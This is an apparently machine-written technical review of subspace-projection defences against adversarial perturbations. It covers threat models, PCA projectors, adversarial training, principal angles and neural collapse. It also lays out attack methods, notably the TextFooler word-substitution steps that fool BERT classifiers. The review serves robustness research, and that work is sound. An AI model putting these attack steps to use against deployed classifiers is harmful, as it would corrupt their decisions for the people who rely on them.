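# Subspace projection and feature disentangling as defences against adversarial perturbations in deep neural networks

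## Adversarial perturbations, features and projections

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes how a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda may name some other animal after an attacker slightly changes the pixel values, even though the two pictures look identical to a person. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and an input that no attacker has altered is called clean.

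Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. They searched for the input change that most increased a network's prediction error, and found that a change computed against one network could also fool another trained on different data. Linear classifiers have the same weakness, according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

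Subspace defences try to remove the perturbation. Ordinary data vary mostly along a small number of directions, in a space that may have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so these defences delete the part of the data that lies outside those directions.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

A claim that a model resists attack means little unless it specifies which attacks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this specification a threat model, which covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want to cause any wrong answer or a particular one, such as making a malware detector classify a malicious program as harmless.

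For images, the usual limit on the attacker's capability is a budget ε on the size of the change δ = x' − x. The two most common measures of size are the ℓ2 norm, which is Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ∞ budget therefore lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, each by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the standard budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255) and 0.5 in ℓ2. Both appear in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of robust models. These budgets are far from equivalent, because changing all 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

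Real attackers do not limit themselves to norm-bounded perturbations, and Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly. They defend testing with these attacks on the grounds that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. However, robustness to small changes does not guarantee robustness to realistic attacks.

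Text has no pixels to nudge. An attacker has to swap, insert or delete words or characters, and the limit is that the meaning should survive. TextFooler, an attack from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, works by substitution:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence falls, which ranks the words by importance.
2. For the most important word it collects up to 50 close synonyms, and keeps those with the same part of speech that leave the sentence's meaning close to the original by an automatic similarity score.
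3. If some candidate flips the prediction, it takes the one closest in meaning. If none does, it takes the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word.

On IMDB film reviews, the attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. The reviews averaged 215 words, so this meant about 13 substitutions each. The attack needed an average of more than 1,100 queries to the model per review.

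TextFooler is a black-box attack, which needs the model's outputs but not its parameters. A white-box attacker also has the parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to each input value. The designer of an adaptive attack knows which defence is in place and builds the attack to defeat it. Carlini and colleagues insist on testing defences against adaptive attacks, following an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. They consider an evaluation against attacks that ignore the defence to be "of very limited utility".

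Most papers report accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has tried to perturb each one. A better attack within the same perturbation budget can only lower this share, so any measured value is an upper bound on the model's true robustness.

### Features and the linear head

Most modern classifiers divide into two parts. A feature extractor h turns the input x into a vector h(x) of d numbers, its features, and a linear head turns those features into one score per class. The head computes

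$$s_c = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c,$$

where the weight vector $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$ belong to class c, and the class with the highest score wins. In BERT, the feature vector is the top-layer output for one special token that gathers information from the whole text. The common base version has d = 768.

An attack on the input changes the features by Δh = h(x') − h(x), called the perturbation features. The extractor is highly non-linear, so a tiny δ can produce a large Δh. The head is linear, so the score of class c changes by exactly $w_c^\top \Delta h$. Any part of Δh that a defender removes before the head therefore has no effect on the prediction.

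### Principal components and the projector

To remove the right part, the defender first has to find where clean features lie, which principal component analysis (PCA) does. The defender subtracts the mean from the features of N clean inputs and stacks the results as the rows of an N × d matrix H. PCA finds the unit vector $v_1$ along which the rows vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to $v_1$, and so on until it has d directions.

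In practice the directions come from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as

$$H = U \Sigma V^\top .$$

The columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, which are non-negative numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. In the geometric interpretation given in *Singular Value Decomposition* (Agron, 2026), a matrix with two columns turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and the input directions that it sends to the ellipse's two axes are perpendicular, even though matrices skew most right angles. The matrix stretches most along the direction that it sends to the long axis. For the feature matrix H, the product Hv lists every input's coordinate along v, so the direction of greatest stretch is the direction of greatest variance. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) explains that the columns of V are the principal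 directions and that the variance along the i-th is σᵢ²/(N − 1).

According to the same review, of all p-dimensional subspaces, the span of the first p principal directions minimises the sum of squared distances between the data points and their projections. This property makes PCA attractive here. The usual measure of what the projection loses is the share of total variance it keeps, (σ₁² + … + σₚ²) divided by the sum of all the σᵢ². There is no principled way to decide how large a share is enough. Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% as a common but subjective cut-off.

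The span of those p directions is the clean subspace. Write $V_p$ for the matrix with $v_1, \dots, v_p$ as its columns. The projector

$$P = V_p V_p^\top$$

keeps the part of a vector inside the clean subspace, and I − P keeps the rest, which the defence discards. (With features that do not average zero, one subtracts the clean mean first.) The two parts are perpendicular and add up to the original vector. Applying P a second time changes nothing.

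A small invented example shows the machinery at work. Suppose d = 2, and four clean inputs have the features (3.4, 3.8) and (4.6, 2.2) in class A, and (−3.4, −3.8) and (−4.6, −2.2) in class B. The mean is zero. The SVD gives $v_1$ = (0.8, 0.6) with σ₁ = 10, and $v_2$ = (−0.6, 0.8) with σ₂ = 2, so the first direction carries 100/104, or 96%, of the variance. Keeping only that direction gives

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

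Suppose the head scores a feature vector (a, b) as 2a − b and answers A when the score is positive. It classifies all four inputs correctly. An attacker then alters the input whose features were (3.4, 3.8), moving them by (−2.6, 1.8) to (0.8, 5.6). The score drops from 3 to −4, and the answer changes to B. Projection moves the attacked features to (3.2, 2.4), which score 4, so the answer is A again.

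The clean input would have projected to (4, 3), with a score of 5, so a shift of (−0.8, −0.6) remains after the projection. This is the residual perturbation, the part of Δh that lies inside the clean subspace, and a larger one would still flip the answer. But a feature change must now have a length of at least 5 to bring this input to the boundary between the classes, whereas a length of 1.34 is enough without the projection.

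### Why dropping directions might help

The example was constructed so that its head puts twice as much weight on the low-variance direction $v_2$ as on $v_1$, which is what an attacker would want. Real classifiers may well do something similar, and Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*. A low-variance direction needs a larger weight to influence a linear classifier's output as much as a high-variance one, in inverse proportion to its standard deviation. The most efficient attack on a two-class linear classifier moves the input along the weight vector, so it exploits the large weights. When they trained a linear classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, many of the lowest-variance directions did have large weights. The main exception to this pattern was the first principal direction, which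 had the largest weight because it lines up with the difference between the class averages.

These defences all rely on the fact that clean data vary along few directions. A defender can remove the other directions with little loss of ordinary accuracy, and doing so blocks every perturbation that depends on them.

Projecting inputs onto the leading principal components of clean data can fail as a defence in two ways. PCA ranks directions by variance and ignores the labels, so it may discard a low-variance direction that separates two classes. An attacker can also perturb an input within the clean subspace, where projection does not remove the change. Even when projection works, the subspace may need many dimensions. For MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues needed 331 of 784 dimensions to keep 99% of the variance.

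Designers have put the projection in three different places.

Bhagoji and colleagues apply the projection to the network's input. They compute the principal directions of the raw training data, project the data onto them, and train a new classifier on the result. Every test input goes through the same projection, which removes the part of the perturbation outside the subspace before the network can amplify it. The size of the remaining part relates directly to the attacker's budget.

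A projector can be applied to fixed features by placing it between the extractor and the head of a network that is already trained. *Subspace Defense* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this with BERT's features as a first experiment. This approach requires no retraining, but the projector has to handle Δh as the extractor produces it, and Δh may be much larger than δ and point in quite different directions.

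The main method of Zheng and colleagues replaces the fixed projector with two linear layers that reduce the features to a few dimensions and expand them again. These layers are trained with the rest of the network, so the extractor can adapt to the bottleneck. Training also penalises statistical dependence between the kept and discarded features. Adding a linear layer would not be enough by itself, at least at the input. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that a network's first layer could already learn a helpful projection there, but that ordinary training does not lead it to one because it does not reward robustness.

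### Adversarial training

Training can reward robustness directly, and the standard defence does so. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples as the model learns and trains the model on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express it as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

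The inner maximisation looks for the allowed perturbation δ that maximises the loss L, which measures the model's error. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that worst-case loss. Early attempts failed because the inner search required too much computation. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the budget, takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back to the edge of the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. This projection enforces the attacker's budget and is unrelated to the clean subspace. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps per training image, which adds seven gradient computations each time an image is used.

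The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. PGD runs from different random starts on the same image produced nearly orthogonal perturbations with similar loss, which suggests that confining perturbations to a few directions may be difficult.

Later models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Bunzel examined 186 robust models published up to 2024. At the same CIFAR-10 budget, the most robust of them reached 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The best ordinary model reached 99.5% on clean images. The robust CIFAR-10 models at that budget averaged 7.6 points lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

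The method must be adjusted for text because a small gradient step cannot change one word into another. Zheng and colleagues follow the usual practice of perturbing the vectors that represent words inside the model. The perturbed vectors used in training need not correspond to actual words, whereas an attack such as TextFooler has to produce readable text.

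## Do clean features and perturbations occupy different subspaces?

Subspace defences need most of the perturbation to lie outside the clean subspace, and the harm has to come from that part too. Take a model with two classes, A and B, and let w = w_A − w_B be the difference between the weight vectors in its head. An attack changes the gap between the two scores by

$$w^\top \Delta h = w^\top P\,\Delta h + w^\top (I-P)\,\Delta h ,$$

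and projection deletes only the last term. Nearly all of Δh could lie outside the clean subspace while the small part inside it flips the answer.

### The spectra of BERT features

Zheng and colleagues looked for a separation between clean features and perturbations in BERT, using SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They ran the test sentences and adversarial versions of them through the model and computed the singular values of the matrices of clean features H, adversarial features H′ and perturbation features ΔH. The singular values of H and ΔH decay faster than those of H′. They infer that clean features and perturbation features each lie in a low-dimensional subspace, that these two subspaces barely overlap, and that adversarial features need a larger subspace.

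Part of this inference is sound. H′ is the sum of H and ΔH, so if the rows of both lay in one k-dimensional subspace, the rows of H′ would too. H′ would then have at most k non-zero singular values, and its spectrum would drop off as early as those of H and ΔH. A long tail of singular values in H′ therefore suggests that the perturbations add directions that are nearly absent from clean features.

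Slower singular-value decay is weaker evidence by itself, because it can occur even when the subspaces overlap completely. Suppose clean features have a singular value of 10 along the direction that separates the classes and 2 along another direction. An attacker multiplies every input's coordinate along the class direction by −0.1, which moves every input just across the boundary at zero. The perturbation features have a single non-zero singular value, 11, along the leading clean direction. The adversarial features have singular values of 2 and 1, which decay more slowly than those of the clean or perturbation features. Projecting onto the leading clean direction would remove none of this perturbation.

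BERT's features probably do not behave quite as in the example, where the attack shrinks them. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial features generally had larger magnitudes than clean ones, with outliers in some dimensions. Some separation between the subspaces is a more likely explanation, but singular values measure only how much each matrix varies along its own directions. Finding the angle between one matrix's directions and another's requires a different calculation.

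### Measuring overlap with principal angles

Principal angles measure the overlap directly. Let 𝒫 be the clean subspace and 𝒬 the span of the leading directions of the perturbation features. The first principal angle θ₁ is the smallest angle between any vector in 𝒫 and any vector in 𝒬:

$$\cos\theta_1 = \max_{u \in \mathcal{P},\; v \in \mathcal{Q},\; \|u\|=\|v\|=1} u^\top v .$$

Each later angle comes from repeating the search among vectors perpendicular to the ones already chosen, so there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. In practice, if the columns of V and W are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of VᵀW give the cosines of all the angles without a search. The subspaces share a direction if any angle is 0°, and they are perpendicular if every angle is 90°.

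The angles also determine the off-subspace fraction, which is the length of the perturbation's part outside the clean subspace divided by its whole length. When 𝒬 has no more dimensions than 𝒫, a unit-length perturbation with coordinates cᵢ along the principal vectors of 𝒬 satisfies

$$(\text{off-subspace fraction})^2 = \sum_i c_i^2 \sin^2\theta_i .$$

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (2019) uses the largest principal angle as the distance between a PCA subspace learned from clean data and one learned from data that an attacker has modified. The smallest angle matters more to a projection defence, because a perturbation along one shared direction passes through the projection even if all the other angles are 90°.

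The answer also depends on which two subspaces are compared. *GraCIAS* (2020) builds a subspace from randomly filtered versions of a single image, and reports that the subspaces of a clean image and its adversarial version are close together, closer than those of clean images from different classes. The perturbation could still be perpendicular to the clean subspace, because a small addition in a new direction may rotate the subspace only slightly.

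Any measured angle also needs a baseline. In BERT's 768-dimensional feature space, a random direction has on average only p/768 of its squared length inside a fixed p-dimensional subspace. For p = 2 that is about 0.3%, which gives an off-subspace fraction of 0.999. For p = 50 the off-subspace fraction is still about 0.97. Because almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to a small subspace, perturbation features could align with clean features far more than chance would predict and still appear to have "minimal overlap".

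Even an exact angle between the clean and perturbation subspaces does not show which part of the perturbation causes the errors. Suppose clean inputs have features (1, 0) and (2, 0) in class A and (−1, 0) and (−2, 0) in class B, and the head predicts A when the first coordinate is positive and B when it is negative. An attacker shifts the features of every class A input by (−3, −4) and those of every class B input by (3, 4). The only principal angle between the two subspaces is 53°, and the off-subspace fraction is 0.8. Projection onto the clean subspace removes the second coordinate, but the head never used it, so all four predictions remain wrong.

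A sentiment classifier may well resemble this example. Training pushes the features of the two classes apart, so the line between the class averages is likely to be one of the main directions in which clean features vary, and putting weight on it helps the head separate the classes. Bhagoji and colleagues saw this alignment in their linear MNIST classifier. An attack along the line between the class averages would stay inside the clean subspace.

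### Shared directions and low-rank perturbations

Papers often use "low-dimensional" for two separate claims about perturbations without distinguishing them. Zheng and colleagues stack the perturbation features of many inputs, so a fast-decaying spectrum means that different inputs share a few directions of change.

This idea goes back to universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many inputs. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes finding them by computing the gradient of the classifier's output at each of many inputs, scaling each gradient to length one, stacking the gradients as rows and taking the leading principal directions. According to that paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) and Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018) provided strong evidence that the span of these directions contains successful perturbations. Khrulkov and Oseledets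 found that the top direction alone was enough for a state-of-the-art attack. A common interpretation, summarised in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026), is that the decision boundaries near different inputs face in similar directions.

Universal perturbations make it plausible that ΔH has a few dominant directions, but they do not show that an attacker has to use those directions. Mądry and colleagues found nearly orthogonal perturbations for a single image, which suggests that an attacker could use many others. Universal perturbations also do not establish the angle between the dominant directions and clean data.

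The other claim concerns one perturbation at a time. Each colour channel of an image perturbation is a matrix of numbers, which one can decompose into singular values. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, did this for 1,000 randomly chosen images in each of several settings, using two attacks and networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. They measured how much an attack changed each singular value of the image. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet and about 80% on CUB-200.

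They also rebuilt perturbations from only the top 20% of their singular values. The median ℓ2 length was 2.44, slightly more than the 2.27 of the original attack. Dropping singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so the extra length presumably comes from rescaling to make the attack succeed again.

The rank of each perturbation as a matrix does not determine how many dimensions a set of perturbations spans in pixel space. If one perturbation brightens the third column of an image and another brightens the hundredth column of a second image, each has rank one, but they are perpendicular directions in pixel space. A collection of such stripes can span as many dimensions as there are columns. Conversely, an attacker who adds the same pattern of random noise to every image uses only one direction in pixel space, even though the pattern has full rank as a matrix. BERT's feature vector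 has no rows and columns, so the result of Liu and colleagues has no direct counterpart there.

Their theoretical argument uses "low-rank" in yet another sense. They approximate the network near an input x as linear, with a Jacobian matrix J(x) that holds the gradient of each class score in one of its C rows. To close a score gap of size m between the correct class y and its nearest rival k, the shortest perturbation is

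$$\delta^* = \frac{m}{\|g\|^2}\, g, \qquad g = J_k(x) - J_y(x),$$

which lies in the span of the rows of J(x), a space of at most C dimensions. But J(x) changes from input to input, so the perturbations of many inputs together may fill a much larger space. And g, laid out as a grid of pixels, can have any rank.

*Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (Jere, Herbig et al., 2020) likewise runs PCA on the rows of one ImageNet image at a time. It rebuilds the image from more and more components and records how many the network needs to settle on its final prediction. Simple classifiers trained on these records detected adversarial images with an average accuracy of 93.36% across different networks and attacks. The components describe the structure of the individual image, not a subspace of clean data.

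### Late principal components and the border of MNIST

MNIST shows how easily a real difference between clean and adversarial data can mislead. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, ran PCA on the pixels of training images and divided each image's coordinate along a component by that component's standard deviation. For each image, they then measured how much the rescaled coordinates varied across the late components, from the 700th of 784 onwards on MNIST and from the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

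Adversarial images had much larger values. Hendrycks and Gimpel report the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, where 50% is chance. For a one-step attack, this probability was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. For an iterative attack, it was 100% on MNIST and between 92% and 93% on the other two. When they forced the attack to keep the variance typical, it failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of CIFAR-10 images.

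Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the MNIST analysis with a stronger attack and again found no difference on the early components and a large one on the late components. They traced the difference to pixels near the border of the image. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a 28 × 28 grid, so these pixels are almost always zero. The last 74 principal components consist mostly of border pixels and hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Typical attacks give the border slightly positive values, which no clean digit has.

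Dividing by a standard deviation that close to zero turns a trace of grey into an enormous number, which probably explains why Hendrycks and Gimpel found that all of their one-step MNIST images were more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR, whose photographs have no blank border. The size of the perturbations may partly explain the disagreement with the earlier CIFAR-10 figures. Carlini and Wagner search for the nearest adversarial example, which was at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.169 on one undefended CIFAR network. A one-step change of 10/255 to every value, the size Hendrycks and Gimpel used, has an ℓ2 length of about 2.2.

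*Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) later reported the same pattern in raw images, where adversarial and benign images were indistinguishable on the major components but clearly distinguishable on the least significant ones. Its derivation suggests a modest explanation. If the perturbation is independent of the data, its variance along each component adds to the clean variance. A perturbation variance of 1 along every component would then raise a clean variance of 10,000 by 0.01%, too little to notice, but would raise a clean variance of 0.01 to 101 times its former value.

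A perturbation spread evenly over all directions would therefore stand out only in the late components. It can be easy to detect there without being concentrated there, and neither property means that the late components cause the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner produced adversarial examples that left the late components unchanged, and the detector missed them.

### Measurements inside the network

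Defences that act on features need evidence from features. Whether clean features and perturbations occupy different subspaces seems to depend on the layer. Panda and Roy (2019), in *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training improves Adversarial Robustness*, examined the first convolutional layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Clean and adversarial features were similar on roughly the first ten principal components and differed on later ones. This supports the idea of separate subspaces, but the first layer does little more than filter the pixels, so the result may not hold for defences such as that of Zheng and colleagues, which act near the network's output.

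Carlini and Wagner obtained a very different result near the output. They tested a detector that measures how densely training examples of the predicted class surround an input in the final hidden layer. Inputs whose features lie in emptier regions score lower. On CIFAR, 80% of adversarial examples scored higher than the original images. Their features had moved into well-populated parts of the wrong class, where a projection onto the clean subspace would presumably change little. The detector did catch the same attack on MNIST.

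The most direct comparison comes from CLIP, a model that maps images and their captions into one feature space. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked ImageNet-V2 images and compared the resulting features with clean ones. Adversarial features had a larger remainder outside the top ten clean principal components and more energy in directions where clean features have little. However, the clean and adversarial distributions differed most along the leading components, especially the first 20, so the perturbation also moves features a long way within the clean subspace.

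Their theory contains the same mixture. They derive an optimal adversarial feature vector under Gaussian assumptions. In coordinates along the principal directions, with clean variance sᵢ along the i-th and a positive constant λ, it is

$$z_i' = \frac{\lambda}{s_i + \lambda}\, z_i , \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_i' - z_i = -\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\, z_i .$$

The perturbation removes most of each coordinate along which clean features vary widely, and barely changes the others. Low-variance directions therefore hold a greater share of the perturbed feature, mainly because the leading coordinates have shrunk. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues interpret this as a move off the clean manifold, but a perturbation of this form lies largely inside the clean subspace, so projection would leave most of it in place.

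An attacker can also partly control an input's distance from clean data. For CLIP on COCO, a set of captioned images, a detector based on the distance to the nearest clean features scored above 99% at separating clean from adversarial inputs, where 50% is chance. When the attacker also tried to keep this distance small, the scores fell to between 68% and 74%. A detector based on how neighbours' distances grow did better, at 84% to 95%.

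Ramanaik and colleagues studied how attacks move features relative to the weights of three vision-language models that answer questions about images. For a layer with weight matrix M, the top singular vectors are the input directions that the layer amplifies most, and the bottom ones are those it nearly erases. They computed the share of the features' squared length that lay in the span of the ten top or ten bottom vectors, before and after an attack on 100 images. The attack did not use these directions.

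In two kinds of projection layer in the models' feed-forward blocks, the share along the bottom directions rose, while the share along the top directions stayed the same or fell. Attention layers showed no such trend. On one model, an attack that steered features towards the bottom directions did far more damage than one that steered them towards the top.

These bottom directions come from the weights and may not be directions of low variance in clean data, so the measurement does not test the premise of Zheng and colleagues. It suggests that an attack can also work by making the next layer erase most of what it receives, so that the model fails for lack of signal. A projector can remove an unwanted addition to the features, but it cannot restore information that the attack has removed.

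### On and off the data manifold

Subspace defences rest on a more general explanation of adversarial examples, which supposes that natural data lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. On this account, training constrains the network only near the surface, and an attack succeeds by moving the input off it into regions where the network's outputs are arbitrary. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, trace this off-manifold conjecture to Tanay and Griffin (2016) and report that it also holds for the features of pre-trained language models, where adversarial texts tend to diverge from natural ones.

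Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, show that the images a network assigns to a class vary in far more dimensions than the manifold of natural images in that class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times to sample the images the network assigns to that class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. The natural images of a class had a dimension of about 10 by the same measure, and about 20 by another.

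A class region that extends in almost every direction will pass close to any image, which would explain why a small perturbation is enough to reach a wrong class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more accurate under attack. This is a correlation, but it suggests that blocking directions that natural images do not use helps defend a network.

A perturbation can move features off the manifold and still survive projection onto the clean subspace, because a linear subspace rules out fewer directions than the manifold would. For example, a circle is one-dimensional but spans a plane, so an attacker can move a point from the circle to its centre without leaving the plane. Nguyen and Luu assume that text features form several disconnected clusters, and the linear span of such clusters includes the empty space between them.

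They replace the flat subspace with a generative model of natural text features, use it to generate random candidates, and move each input to the closest one. On IMDB reviews, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 2.3% to 44.2%, with clean accuracy unchanged at about 92%. Evidently, much of the harm came from perturbations that moved inputs off the manifold of natural text features. The remaining failures could come from an imperfect model of the manifold or from attacks that stayed on it.

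Nguyen and Luu, who favour the off-manifold view, acknowledge that Gilmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated adversarial examples on the manifold. They also cite Stutz and colleagues (2019), who concluded that these examples are essentially generalisation errors, meaning natural inputs that the model gets wrong and an attacker has searched for. Text attacks seem well suited to finding them, because swapping a few synonyms often produces a sentence that a person might have written. Projection cannot correct these errors, even with a perfect model of the manifold, because the inputs already lie on it. Improving the classifier's accuracy on natural data would reduce them.

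Attackers may even have a reason to stay close to the manifold. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) considers attackers who cannot see the target network and must build their perturbations on a substitute. It argues that the off-manifold part of a perturbation exploits quirks of the substitute and fails on other networks. Its method therefore suppresses that part with simple operations, such as resizing the image or reducing its colour depth, and keeps the perturbation within the same budget. This already removes much of what a subspace defence would remove.

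## What a fixed projection removes and what it lets through

A projector is linear, so its effect on an attack follows from one line of algebra. If the attack turns the clean features h into h + Δh, then

$$P(h + \Delta h) = Ph + P\,\Delta h .$$

The defence discards (I − P)Δh and passes on the residual perturbation PΔh at full length.

The two parts of Δh are perpendicular, so projection leaves a perturbation with off-subspace fraction η at √(1 − η²) of its original length. The remaining length falls slowly until η is very close to one. A fraction of 0.9 leaves 44% of the length, and a fraction of 0.99 still leaves 14%.

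### A worked example

Suppose the features have three coordinates and the third is always zero for clean inputs, so the projection sets it to zero. The head has weight difference w = (1, 0, 0.5) and no constant term, and a positive score means the input is classified correctly. A clean input with features h = (2, 1, 0) scores 2.

| Δh | Score without projection | Score with projection |
|---|---|---|
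| (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 0, −4) | −1 | 1 |
| (−3, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| (−3, 0, 8) | 3 | −1 |

The perturbation (−1, 0, −4) lowers the score by 3, and 2 of those points come from the third coordinate. Projection restores those 2 points, which makes the answer correct again. The perturbation (−3, 0, 0) produces the same wrong score but stays within the clean subspace, so projection has no effect on it.

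In the last row, projection turns a right answer into a wrong one. The term it deletes, $w^\top (I-P)\Delta h$, can have either sign. Here it was raising the score, which offset the drop caused by the part of the perturbation inside the subspace.

Stopping one particular perturbation is also much easier than making the model robust. Moving against w lowers the score most efficiently. Without the projection, a perturbation of length 1.79 in that direction brings this input to the boundary. With the projection, the attacker needs a length of 2, only 12% more, even though the projection stops the much longer perturbation (−1, 0, −4).

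Because the projection matrix P is symmetric, $w^\top P h = (Pw)^\top h$, so projecting the features h is the same as keeping them and replacing the head's weights w with Pw. If the clean score stays the same, the shortest feature change that flips the prediction grows by a factor of ‖w‖/‖Pw‖, which is large only when most of w lies outside the clean subspace. With more than two classes, the same holds for the difference between any two classes' weight vectors.

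If w lies entirely inside the clean subspace, then Pw = w, so projecting just before the head changes no score, on clean or attacked inputs. This argument doesn't apply to a projection at the input or between earlier layers, because the later layers are non-linear and may respond strongly to directions outside the clean subspace.

### How weights outside the subspace arise

Gradient descent can leave a network with weights that respond to directions absent from the training data. Each update to a linear head is a weighted sum of training features, so if those features all lie in a subspace, the part of the weights outside it keeps its random initial values. That part has no effect on clean inputs, whose features also lie in the subspace, but an attacker can exploit it with a perturbation that moves the features outside the subspace.

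Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for the input layer of a small network. The network has m hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative, and training adjusts only the first layer. The data lie in a subspace that leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions unused. For an input that activates k of the units, the part of the network's gradient at right angles to the subspace has a length of at least

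$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{2d}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random starting weights. If half the units are active and the data use a tenth of the dimensions, the bound is about 0.47. This does not shrink as the input dimension grows, so a change much shorter than the input itself can be enough to alter the answer.

When the unused dimensions greatly outnumber the hidden units, Melamed and colleagues also construct a small perturbation, perpendicular to the data subspace, that flips the network's prediction on many inputs. This is the best case for a projection defence, because projecting onto the data subspace removes the perturbation completely and leaves clean inputs unchanged.

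Real data fit the assumption only roughly. On CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 principal components hold 90% of the variance and 216 hold 95%, so training has some effect on the weights along the remaining directions. Melamed and colleagues show that, without a projector, starting from smaller random weights or adding an L2 penalty (a cost on the squared size of the weights) makes the network more robust to perturbations perpendicular to the data.

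### Neural collapse

Long training may remove the weights outside the subspace altogether. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network on seven datasets and kept going well after the training error had reached zero. In the last layer they observed four changes, which they named neural collapse:

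1. The features of all training images in a class shrink towards the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two tends to −1/(C − 1), the widest separation possible for all pairs at once.
3. The head's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
4. The network's decision becomes a choice of the nearest class mean.

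The centred class means sum to zero, so C of them span C − 1 dimensions. The means of ten classes would span nine dimensions and sit about 96° apart, and the means of two classes would lie on a single line.

The alignment of the head matters most for a defence. If collapse were complete, PCA on the training features would find those C − 1 dimensions, and the head's weights would lie inside them. Projecting onto them just before the head would remove nothing the head uses. This is an inference, since Papyan and colleagues did not study projections.

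Some theory suggests that modern networks tend towards this state. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) study residual networks, which are widely used for images, and transformers, the family that includes BERT. They prove that with a penalty on the weights, the parameters that minimise the training objective produce approximately collapsed features, and that the approximation improves with depth. In their experiments with image and language data, deeper networks collapsed more. The proof assumes that all classes are equally common, and it describes the best possible parameters, which training may not reach.

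Intuitively, the penalty produces the alignment because a weight on a direction that no training feature uses increases the penalty without reducing the error, so the optimum has no such weights. The L2 penalty studied by Melamed and colleagues works the same way. A well-regularised network may therefore already lack the weakness that a projection before the head is meant to fix.

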